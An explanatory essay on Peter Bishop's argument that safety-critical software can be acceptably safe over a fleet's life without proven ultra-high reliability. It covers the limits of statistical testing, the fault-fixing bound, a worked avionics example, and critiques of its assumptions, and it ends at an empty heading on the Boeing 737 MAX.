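# Peter Bishop on whether safety-critical software must be ultra-reliable

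## Why testing cannot show that software almost never fails

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people, as with the programs that move an airliner's control surfaces or shut down a nuclear reactor. Regulators want grounds for trusting such a program before it enters service, but engineers have struggled to provide them for the most demanding uses. Peter Bishop is a professor at City, University of London and chief scientist at the computer safety consultancy Adelard. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop (2013) argued that a system can be safe over its whole life even if nobody can show beforehand that its software almost never fails.

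A fault is a defect in the software, or in its specification, that makes it fail under some conditions. A dangerous failure occurs when the software behaves in a way that could lead to an accident. A fault can cause no failures for years and then cause several. For software that runs continuously, engineers use the failure rate λ, the expected number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. For software that acts only in an emergency, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on any one occasion when it has to act.

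Civil aviation sets the best-known target. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour or less. Regulators derived this figure by allowing one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours, assuming (arbitrarily, as they admitted) that about 100 conditions could cause one, and dividing the allowance equally among them. The FAA treats such figures as a supplement to engineering judgment, and the version of the guidance in force in the early 1990s left software faults out of the calculation.

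Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, objected to that omission in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They did not think the target absurd. A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems. But they argued that if the number came from a genuine risk analysis, it had to cover design faults too, and somebody then had to show that the software met it. Such a target demands ultra-high reliability, meaning a failure rate too low for any feasible test to confirm.

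### What a failure-free test is worth

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours on realistic inputs without failing, which is the best possible test result. To estimate how much longer it will run before its first failure, Littlewood and Strigini assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further t hours, for a given λ, is e^(−λt). Because λ is unknown, they started from a prior, a probability distribution representing what an assessor believes about λ before seeing how the system performs, and updated it on the test result.

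For the prior they chose the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The two numbers a and b encode the assessor's beliefs, and the expected failure rate is a/b. The chance of seeing no failures in t₀ hours is e^(−λt₀). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with b + t₀ in place of b, and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives the probability of surviving t more hours:

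R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

An assessor with no prior knowledge ought to have very small a and b, but if both shrink to zero and the test shows no failures, the result is no longer a usable probability distribution. Littlewood and Strigini instead gave every possible rate equal weight, which amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula becomes

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. Reaching a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours this way would take 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

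They admitted that this prior was unrealistic, since real assessors know something about how a team built the program. So they also worked backwards from a far easier requirement, a median time to failure of a million hours, to find what an assessor must believe before a thousand-hour test to be satisfied after it. One prior that just meets the requirement has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An assessor who holds it gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test begins, and the test raises that to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. Choosing a different prior within the family does not help.

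Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a parallel result in the same year using classical statistics. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. With ten copies tested at once, the expected wait for a single failure is 114,155 years. Ten thousand copies would reduce it to 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten.

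Repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem either. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first and those that cause rare failures later, so each repair takes more testing and improves reliability less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs to the failure rate required in aviation, and found that exposing the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

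### Evidence from outside the test

If a test adds so little confidence, the rest has to come from elsewhere, and Littlewood and Strigini considered several other sources, including the developer's record. Suppose a method has produced an ultra-reliable product on each of n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else. The expected chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, there is still one chance in twelve that the next product will fall short, and hardly any method had even that good a documented record. There was also no measure of how similar two software projects are, so success with an automatic landing system might be only weak evidence of success with a fly-by-wire system.

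*SILs and Software* (Bishop 2005) makes a related complaint about IEC 61508, an international standard that sorts safety functions into four integrity levels and recommends development methods for each. Bishop found no technical basis for the link between these methods and the failure rates attached to the levels. His example was a real 200,000-line system whose developers had followed the practices for the lowest level, which calls for at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. His deliberately pessimistic model predicted only 1,440 to 2,880 hours. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which was better than predicted, but the run was far too short to show whether the system met the level's requirement.

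Design diversity, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the majority output is used, would be more promising if the versions failed independently, but that is doubtful. Butler and Finelli worked through a case with three versions, each of which fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together in about three runs in a trillion, and at one run per second the system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in a single hour could be as high as one in a hundred. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this can happen even when teams never communicate, because some inputs are hard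 for everybody. Butler and Finelli added that experiments can reveal this dependence in mediocre programs but can never rule it out in excellent ones, because the joint failures that matter would be too rare to observe.

Mathematical proof is the remaining option. A proof can contain errors, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce that risk. They worried more that the formal description of the program and its surroundings used in a proof may not match the world. They thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem in that class.

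Littlewood and Strigini describe how an assessor can combine a good record, diverse versions and a clean test in the same Bayesian framework. The combined evidence is better than any one source alone, but they expected the improvement to be modest. In their view, engineers might well build a program that meets the target, but they would not know that it did until after a very large amount of use.

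### How wide the gap is

Bishop put numbers on the problem. Assume that tests have shown each system's rate of catastrophic failure to be no worse than 10⁻⁴ per hour, which takes roughly a year of failure-free running. Put 100 critical systems on each aircraft and let the world's jet airliners fly 5 × 10⁷ hours a year. Then

10⁻⁴ × 100 × 5 × 10⁷ = 500,000

fatal accidents a year would be compatible with the tests. The actual number of airliner accidents was around 40 a year, from all causes, pilot error included. The 500,000 is a ceiling and nobody's forecast, so the comparison does not prove that avionics software meets its target. It does show how little of the good record anyone could have inferred from testing beforehand.

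Bishop reported an often-claimed limit on what testing can demonstrate, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and credited it to Jean-Claude Laprie. Many other writers have attributed such a limit to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) the two denied having set one. The 10⁻⁴ that does appear in the 1993 paper comes from a British nuclear guideline. They had shown how much failure-free operation supports a given claim at a given level of confidence, and left readers to judge whether that much was practical. More had since become practical, because cheap computers can run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but this raises doubts about whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also drew a distinction they had neglected in 1993. Good development practice is evidence that software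 may contain no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate, and a later argument about fault-freeness builds on that idea.

Testing does work when the requirement is modest. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has a software-based primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) recalled in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that this system needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻³, and that statistical testing eventually demonstrated it with high confidence. The protection system as a whole had a far stricter requirement, 10⁻⁷, but it also included a separate hard-wired backup. Establishing a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free demands. Real demands may come a year apart, but testers can simulate them one after another. A flight control program has no such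 idle time to skip, because it handles ten or more inputs every second of its working life.

### The objection that statistics do not suit software

Some engineers reject this way of reasoning because software does not wear out, and the same program given the same inputs in the same state always does the same thing. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) criticized the use of the Bernoulli process, the model behind many statistical tests of software. This model treats each run as a coin toss with a fixed probability of failure, unaffected by earlier runs.

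They argued that stored state breaks that assumption. A program with a 16-bit counter may work correctly 65,535 times and fail on the next run, when the counter wraps round to zero. The environment can break it too. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail on 29 February 2020. The environment can also change without anyone noticing. They cited the Ariane 5 rocket accident, in which a small change in use from its predecessor, Ariane 4, had catastrophic effects on the software's behaviour.

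Littlewood and Strigini answered that these are examples of bad testing. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tester must sample the dates on which it will run, and omitting them is a textbook mistake. The coin-toss model suits reactor protection well, because demands are rare and one is unlikely to affect the next. For software with stored state, they pointed to methods they had published 25 years earlier in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency.

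Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gave a fuller reply in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022). He argued that an analyst must first define a trial as a known starting state, an input that triggers the software, and an outcome. If the tester resets the memory before each trial, the counter never reaches its limit. In the leap-day case, the date is an input, and every future date lies outside the range already observed. No sound model would therefore have produced the high confidence that Daniels and Tudor described. But Ladkin agreed with them that nobody can simply take the required number of test hours from the IEC 61508 table and apply it to any program.

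Ladkin's answer is statistically sound, but in practice testers cannot sample an input they do not know about, as one of his own examples shows. When experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals around a ship in the North Sea, its radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer then told them that the radar did not use those signals, but the makers of its components revealed that one small part did.

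People have long disagreed about whether probability applies to deterministic software. In a mailing-list exchange with Tudor, Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreed that the randomness lies in the environment rather than in the program, and gave this as the reason for using probability. Nine years later, Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, were still answering the view that deterministic software rules out statistical models.

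Daniels and Tudor preferred to rely on formal methods and on the record of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, the industry's standards for developing airborne software. In nearly 30 years, they wrote, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. Littlewood and Strigini called the record extraordinarily impressive, but replied that an appeal to 30 years of experience is itself a statistical argument, and a loose one. Anyone making it would have to show that most systems really achieved 10⁻⁹ and that the standard was the reason. The record also covers only failures to implement requirements, so it excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. As Daniels and Tudor themselves noted, the software in those crashes did what its requirements specified, and the requirements were unsafe. A defect in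 the specification counts as a fault in the sense used here, so those crashes belong in any tally of the harm faults have caused.

Both sides agree that statistical testing cannot show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ target before it enters service. If Daniels and Tudor are right about the models, a test without failures is even weaker evidence than Littlewood and Strigini calculated. The 1993 paper had mentioned an alternative, which was to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be ultra-reliable. Bishop took up a version of this idea and asked whether the software itself must meet the target. A software failure leads to an accident that puts passengers at risk only if the backup systems and the crew fail to contain it. Engineers can also remove a fault once it has shown itself, which limits how many failures it can cause across a fleet.

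## Bishop's 2013 argument: fixing faults limits the number of accidents

The 10⁻⁹ target applies to every hour of flight, so anyone who claims before the first delivery that software meets it needs to know the software's failure rate extremely well. Bishop instead set out to limit the expected number of accidents from software faults over the life of a fleet. This allows the hourly risk to be higher when the system is new than later. He thought a fixed failure rate was the wrong way to describe software that engineers can repair.

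Aviation already counts risk over a fleet's life in some settings. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives one version of the requirement for commercial aircraft, which is that no catastrophic failure condition should be expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. US regulators also count this way when they learn of a defect in aircraft already flying. Under the 2025 draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, engineers multiply how often the defect shows up by the hours the affected aircraft have left to fly, the chance that each occurrence leads to an unsafe outcome, and the fraction of people on board whom that outcome would kill. The result is measured in "weighted events", so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as half an event. For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the guideline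 for considering a mandatory correction is 0.02 weighted events.

The handbook covers known defects and is not meant for judging whether a design should have been certified. Bishop wanted to make a similar calculation before the software enters service, when its faults are still unknown.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the software contains a single fault, which has just caused a dangerous failure somewhere in the fleet. Engineers have to work out what went wrong, and they succeed with probability p_diag. They then have to repair the fault correctly in every copy, which they do with probability p_repair. The chance that a failure leads to a successful fix is

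p_fix = p_diag × p_repair

If the attempt does not succeed, the fault remains and can cause another failure, after which the engineers can try again. Bishop assumed that earlier attempts do not change the probability of success. With p_fix = 0.5, there is a 50% chance that the first failure is the last and a 25% chance that the second is. In general, the nth failure is the last with probability (1 − p_fix)^(n−1) × p_fix, so the number of failures follows a geometric distribution.

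Its mean, m, follows from a short argument. One failure has to happen, and with probability 1 − p_fix the engineers are then back where they started. So m = 1 + (1 − p_fix)m, which gives

m = 1/p_fix

A program with N dangerous faults therefore causes at most N/p_fix dangerous failures on average. The true average may be lower, because some faults may never show themselves before the fleet retires. If each dangerous failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then

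expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

This result, the fault-fixing bound, requires estimates of only three quantities and no prior distribution. When N is much smaller than p_fix/p_acc, the bound is far below one and is also roughly the probability that the software ever causes an accident.

The formula omits the failure rate λ because it assumes that no copy of the software fails again while engineers are attempting a fix. Operators could ensure this by grounding the fleet after every dangerous failure. λ then affects how soon failures occur, but not how many. If p_fix is 0.1, a fault causes ten failures on average. Those ten failures would take about 10,000 fleet operating hours at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, and about a million hours at 10⁻⁵.

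For the same reason, the bound does not depend on the size of the fleet. A larger fleet accumulates hours faster, so it reaches its last failure sooner. With a constant failure rate, by contrast, every additional hour adds to the expected number of accidents. If faults are fixed, one fault with p_fix = 0.1 and p_acc = 0.001 leads to at most 0.01 expected accidents, however long the fleet flies.

If the specification is wrong, tests based on it may greatly underestimate the failure rate. The fault-fixing bound does not contain λ, so it still holds in this case, provided that N includes faults in the specification.

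Engineers can sometimes estimate how many faults a program contains, but they cannot tell from that number how often the program will fail. The software researcher Derek Jones said on a mailing list that there was no way to derive the failure rate from the number of faults. Bishop (2020) replied, in *What do we know about software reliability?*, that the number of faults can be linked to expected long-term losses if engineers fix faults after incidents. In the same discussion, he referred to an older theory of his, which gives the worst possible reliability at a chosen future time for a program with N faults.

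The older theory also relies on fixing faults, and assumes that engineers always remove a fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault with rate λ is still there after t hours with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the failure rate is λe^(−λt). This is never more than 1/(et), where e is about 2.718, whatever the value of λ, because faults that cause frequent failures have probably been removed by then and those that rarely cause failures contribute little. With N faults, the limit on the expected failure rate is N/(et), which falls as operation continues but does not directly limit the number of accidents. The 2013 argument adds up the failures over the fleet's whole life, allows for unsuccessful repairs, and takes account of the backup systems and crew that can stop a failure from causing an accident.

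### What happens if the fleet keeps flying

Operators often keep a fleet in service while engineers look for a fault. In December 2018, after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, or one every two or three years. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing prepared what everyone expected to be a quick software change. A second MAX crashed before the change was ready.

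Bishop extended the model to cover such delays. Let τ(t) be the total number of hours that all copies of the software have run by calendar time t. Without any fixing, the expected number of failures by then is λτ(t). The calculation begins by finding the time t′ at which this number reaches the basic limit:

λτ(t′) = N / p_fix

If diagnosis and repair take a further time Δt, the fleet goes on accumulating hours until t′ + Δt. The limit on failures, and with it the limit on accidents, grows by the factor

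k = τ(t′ + Δt) / τ(t′)

For a program with several faults, Bishop pessimistically assumed that each fault causes failures at the full rate λ and that engineers can remove only one fault after each failure. He also assumed that repairs introduce no new faults and that an unsuccessful repair leaves the failure rate unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the last failure before the fix arrives at its average point, though it may come earlier or later. For a fleet that grows by the same number of units each month, this assumption cannot make the calculated total of failures too low. The extra failures during a repair depend on the size of the fleet at the time, which is proportional to the square root of the hours the fleet has flown so far, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

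For software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor protection system, λ is the pfd multiplied by the number of demands per hour. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

### The avionics example

Bishop illustrated the model with an imaginary avionics unit. Its maker sells ten a month, and each runs 60% of the time. He set N at 1, assuming that the developers had thoroughly tested and analysed the critical parts. He again used 10⁻⁴ per hour for λ, the rate he had assumed testing could demonstrate.

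He put p_fix at only 0.1 because dangerous incidents happen in flight and investigators have to reconstruct them afterwards from recorded data, though a good support team should nearly always repair a fault it understands. He put p_acc at 0.001. Studies suggested that design diversity reduces dangerous failures by a factor of a hundred at most, and he allowed another factor of ten for a crew acting under stress. He considered these estimates realistic, but there are substantial doubts about them.

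If operators ground the fleet after each failure, the limits are 1/0.1 = 10 failures and 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 accidents.

To find the effect of a delay, let c be the number of units sold per month and u the fraction of time each unit runs. The total running time after t months is

τ(t) = cut²/2

which comes to 3t² unit-months, or about 2,190t² hours if a month has 730 hours. Ten failures at 10⁻⁴ per hour take 100,000 hours, and the fleet reaches that total after about 6.8 months. If the fix takes three more months, the relevant time is 9.8 months, by which point the fleet has run for about 208,500 hours. So k is about 2.1, and the limits rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents. A delay of one month gives 13 failures, and a delay of two months gives 17.

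A three-month delay thus roughly doubles the expected harm. If every accident kills everyone on board, 0.021 accidents is also close to the FAA's guideline of 0.02 weighted events. This comparison indicates scale only roughly, since the guideline concerns a defect that engineers have already identified.

### An error in the hourly rate

To compare the result with the 10⁻⁹ target, Bishop divided the expected accidents by the hours the fleet would fly during five years of sales. He gave this total as about 1.6 × 10⁷ hours, but his formula gives only half as many:

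10 × 0.6 × 60² / 2 = 10,800 unit-months, or about 7.9 × 10⁶ hours

The published figure is what the formula gives without the division by two. The average accident rate with a three-month delay is therefore about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, not 1.3 × 10⁻⁹. Bishop also wrote that a shorter delay, such as one month, would bring the average below 10⁻⁹. With the corrected total, the average is 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ for a one-month delay and 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ even for an immediate fix.

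The same error affects his comparison of different failure rates, which assumes a three-month delay and five years of operation. The table shows his results next to the corrected ones.

| Failure rate λ (per hour) | Expected accidents over the fleet's life, with fixing | Average accidents per hour, no fixing | Average with fixing, as published | Average with fixing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
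| 10⁻³ | 0.058 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.021 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.013 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the main example, fixing faults reduces the average accident rate by a factor of about 38, which is less than the two orders of magnitude that Bishop reported. Without fixing, the expected totals for the fleet over five years are about 790 dangerous failures and 0.79 accidents.

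The error does not affect the lifetime count of 0.021 accidents, which is calculated without the five-year total. The count is also more informative than the average rate, which depends heavily on how long the fleet flies because later hours increase the divisor without raising the limit on accidents. If sales continued at the same pace for a little over eight years, the corrected average would fall to 10⁻⁹, but the early passengers would have been no safer.

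The table also shows that the result depends on λ, though weakly, once there is a delay. In the example, raising λ a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, multiplies the expected accidents by about 4.4. Bishop (2016) wrote in a mailing-list message, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, that an initial rate of 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻³ makes little difference to long-term safety.

Faster sales also raise the limit, because more copies are flying while engineers work on a fix. Selling 100 units a month instead of ten raises it from 0.021 to 0.058 accidents, exactly as a tenfold increase in λ would. Only grounding the fleet makes the limit fully independent of failure rate and fleet size.

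In the same message he added that the argument is not sensitive to changes in the operational profile, the mix of conditions in which the software runs. This is an advantage over ordinary statistical testing, whose results may not hold for a different mix. But when fixes are delayed, a change of profile can still affect the result somewhat by altering λ.

### How Bishop proposed to use it

Bishop acknowledged that safety standards and regulators did not accept this kind of argument, and that early users might face a higher risk than later ones. He therefore suggested using it as a second line of argument to support a different main claim, for example that the critical parts of the software contain no dangerous faults. Even if that claim is false, the fault-fixing bound gives a high probability, about 98% in the example, that the software will never cause an accident.

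He also thought the formula could guide spending on safety. In the basic version, engineers can cut the expected accidents tenfold by reducing N or p_acc tenfold, or by raising p_diag tenfold, so they can compare the costs and find the cheapest option. Sending more data to the flight recorder might make faults easier to diagnose and cost less than searching for the last few faults before release. A backup system built with different technology might double the cost, but it could reduce p_acc by several orders of magnitude.

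Delays in fixing faults make these options less equal. If better recording raised p_fix from 0.1 to 1 in the avionics example, every failure would lead to a successful fix. But with a three-month delay, the limit would fall from 0.021 accidents to about 0.006, less than a fourfold improvement, because most of the remaining failures would happen while the engineers were preparing the fix. A tenfold reduction in p_acc would still reduce the limit tenfold.

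Operators can reduce the extra failures caused by delay if they repair faults faster or limit the fleet's growth during a trial period. If the maker sold five units a month instead of ten, the fleet would take about 9.6 months to reach its first 100,000 hours, and a three-month delay would lead to 17 expected failures instead of 21.

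## Whether the assumptions behind the fault-fixing bound hold

In his 2016 message, Bishop reduced the argument to three conditions. The overall system must have some fallback that prevents disaster, the software must contain relatively few dangerous faults, and engineers must be fairly likely to fix a fault once they find it. Anyone who relies on the argument must also accept that a low average risk over the fleet's life makes up for a higher risk at the start.

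Errors in the estimates compound, because the formula multiplies and divides them. With the fleet grounded after each failure, the avionics example gave a limit of 0.01 accidents. Keep p_fix at 0.1, but suppose that there are ten dangerous faults instead of one, and that one failure in a hundred leads to an accident instead of one in a thousand. The limit is then

10 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 1 expected accident

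and a three-month delay in each fix raises it to 1.3.

### How many dangerous faults there are

Bishop's choice of N = 1 is hard to check, but his older figures give a rough idea of how many faults to expect. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) wrote that good conventional development leaves between 0.1 and 1 fault per thousand lines of code. Even at the lower rate, a 200,000-line system would contain about 20 faults. Many of those would be harmless, and the critical part of a program may be small, but even 10,000 lines would contain about one fault at that rate.

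Bishop suggested estimating N from experience with similar systems, for instance from the FAA's airworthiness directives, which order operators to correct unsafe conditions in aircraft already in service. A fault that never appears before the fleet retires causes no accidents, so counting only the faults that did appear gives roughly the right N. The count would still miss failures that nobody traced to software, and faults yet to appear in fleets still flying.

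Bishop also cited a 1996 study of avionics software by Martin Shooman. Shooman tentatively estimated between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for systems whose failures had led to directives, and a much lower limit for systems with no such failures on record. These are failure rates, so they do not give a value for N. Bishop called for more research on the quantities in his model, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini restated the bound in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) without any measured values. Nobody appears to have published a count of dangerous faults for this purpose.

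Faults also occur unevenly, which an average doesn't show. Daniels and Tudor cited an analysis of a numerical library in which about 80% of components had no defects. They wrote that if a program has ten components and ten defects, two of the components most likely contain all ten. Faults may be spread unevenly across whole programs too. An average of one dangerous fault could mean that nine programs in ten have none and the tenth has ten. The formula would still give the right average across all the programs, but the limit for the fleet running the tenth program would be ten times higher. The first dangerous failure is therefore a reason to raise the estimate of N as well as to fix the fault.

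N includes faults that present conditions never trigger, so the basic limit stays the same if the fleet starts to fly in new conditions. Bishop claimed this advantage in 2016. With test evidence, by contrast, Daniels and Tudor would restart the count of failure-free hours after any change to the software, even a repair. But the safeguards must also work in the new conditions. Bishop and colleagues put the chance that the first version of Ariane 5's control system would destroy the rocket at 100%, and fixing faults later cannot save the first flight in such a case.

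### Whether repairs work

With p_fix = 0.1, engineers make nine unsuccessful attempts on average before they fix a fault. This may not be pessimistic enough, because 0.1 is an average over faults, and some faults are much harder to diagnose than others. Suppose that half have a p_fix of 0.19 and half have 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but the expected number of failures per fault is about 53 instead of ten, because the hard faults cause 100 failures each on average. Bishop's assumption that the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next may be too cautious, since each failure gives investigators more data, but that caution offers no protection against a fault that leaves no useful trace in the flight recorder.

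A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that this is much harder to model than a repair with no effect, which is easy to model with one extra parameter, such as Bishop's p_fix. They warned that the harm a repair could do by introducing a fault has no upper limit. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure arising from the repair. A regulator who has to approve the fix therefore faces the original testing problem again.

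Bishop's model assumes that repairs never introduce faults, though he accepted that they occasionally do. He argued that one can treat a new fault in the same section of code as the old fault with a lower p_fix. If the repair makes failures more frequent, the new rate might still be limited by how often the program runs that section. His argument does not cover repairs that break something elsewhere in the program, or new faults whose failures are harder for the crew or backup systems to contain.

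Extending the calculation behind the bound gives an idea of how much the extra faults matter. Let q be the probability that a failure leads to a change that adds a dangerous fault similar to the old one. The expected number of failures from one original fault and all the faults that follow from its repair is

m = 1 + (1 − p_fix)m + qm

so m = 1/(p_fix − q), provided q is smaller than p_fix. In the avionics example, engineers understand the problem after only about one failure in ten. If they change the software only then, and one change in ten adds a dangerous fault, q is 0.01 and m rises from 10 to about 11. Occasional new faults therefore do little damage to Bishop's result. The expected failures double if q is 0.05, and they have no finite limit once q reaches p_fix. The calculation also assumes that new faults are no more deadly than old ones, so it does not answer Littlewood and Strigini's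 worry about a single disastrous repair.

Littlewood and Strigini drew on data that E. N. Adams of IBM published in 1984. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of operation. Faults this rare support Bishop's argument. The fleet in his example runs for a total of about 900 years during five years of sales, so each such fault would cause about 0.18 failures in that time, compared with the ten that the formula allows.

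Adams also found that some large systems stopped improving after a long history of repairs, because the next repair was as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable. In the extended calculation, this is roughly the point at which q equals p_fix. A small, carefully developed control program should be far from that point, but a large program that engineers revise for decades may not be.

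Bishop and colleagues made a similar concession in 2021, writing about self-driving vehicles. They said that with machine-learning systems, as with mature and very complex conventional software, one cannot assume that attempts to remove defects will reduce the pfd. It might go up and down without a trend. The fault-fixing bound gives no reassurance about such a system.

### Whether other safeguards catch the failures

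The value of p_acc in the avionics example depends on a hundredfold reduction from design diversity and a further tenfold reduction from the crew. For the reduction from diversity, Bishop cited experiments by Knight and Leveson and by Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla.

Students at two American universities wrote the 27 versions that Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. In the million tests that followed, six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. More than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.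 Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) analysed 36,123 programs written to a single specification, then 89,402 programs written to 60 specifications. They found that using different programming languages added little benefit. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), includes this work and reports that pairing two reliable programs reduced the probability of an undetected failure about a hundredfold on average. The programs were small entries to an online programming competition.

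Bishop's example assumes the largest improvement he thought diversity could achieve, and other experiments found smaller gains. In a NASA experiment he described in his 1995 review, groups of three versions failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. In a later flight-control experiment, the improvement was about 13-fold, or 58-fold if the voting system also corrected errors. With a fourfold reduction and the same help from the crew, p_acc would be 0.025, and the limit in the avionics example would rise from 0.01 accidents to 0.25.

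Detecting a failure is also useful only if the system can then do something safe. A reactor can shut down when two programs disagree, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Airbus addressed this with pairs of computers in which one monitors the other. If they disagree, the pair switches itself off and another pair takes over.

None of this helps much when every version follows the same mistaken specification. In a German experiment with reactor software, only 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but ten of those were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the ordinary programming mistakes but left most of the specification faults, which separate teams are likely to share. An assessor therefore cannot estimate p_acc from typical faults and apply it to the few that survive into service.

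Daniels and Tudor gave two examples from the Airbus A320. In Warsaw in 1993, an aircraft overran the runway after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late, because the requirements did not allow them to deploy until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In São Paulo in 2007, another overran the runway after the pilot pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, while the requirements called for both levers to be at idle or reverse. The requirements were only contributing factors in these accidents, but a second program written to the same requirements would have behaved the same way.

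Cost used to be another obstacle to diversity, since several versions cost several times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many versions again. Cheaper versions do not correct a bad specification. In 1995 Bishop advised considering diversity at a higher level, such as a protective system that does its job in a different way. This is a better basis for a low p_acc than several programs written to one specification, but engineers have to make the case separately for each system.

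### Who bears the early risk

Before engineers fix any faults, the accident rate in the avionics example could be as high as 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 100 times the target. Bishop called the approach potentially controversial for this reason. With a three-month delay, the fleet reaches the limit of 0.021 accidents within its first 9.8 months. The passengers who fly in those months bear nearly all the risk the calculation covers, and later passengers benefit from what engineers learned.

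The problem grows if manufacturers use the argument for many systems at once. With 100 critical systems on each aircraft, each with the example's figures, the initial accident rate could reach 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one per 100,000 flight hours. The limit over the fleet's life would be 2.1 accidents. The regulators' original allowance of one serious accident per ten million hours, for all systems together, comes to about 0.8 over the same five years. A regulator might tolerate the argument for one unusual system, but at these values it could not justify approving a whole aircraft.

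In Bishop's defence, 10⁻⁷ is an upper bound. If avionics software fails as rarely as Shooman estimated, the same safeguards would bring the accident rate to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ per hour from the first flight. But Shooman worked from service records, which do not exist when a regulator has to decide about new software.

Early users may also be safer with the new system than without it. Littlewood and Strigini noted that human surgeons make enough mistakes that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, and that fly-by-wire controls can protect an aircraft against some pilot errors. This defence is weaker where the alternative is already very safe, as in modern airliners.

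### The Boeing 737 MAX

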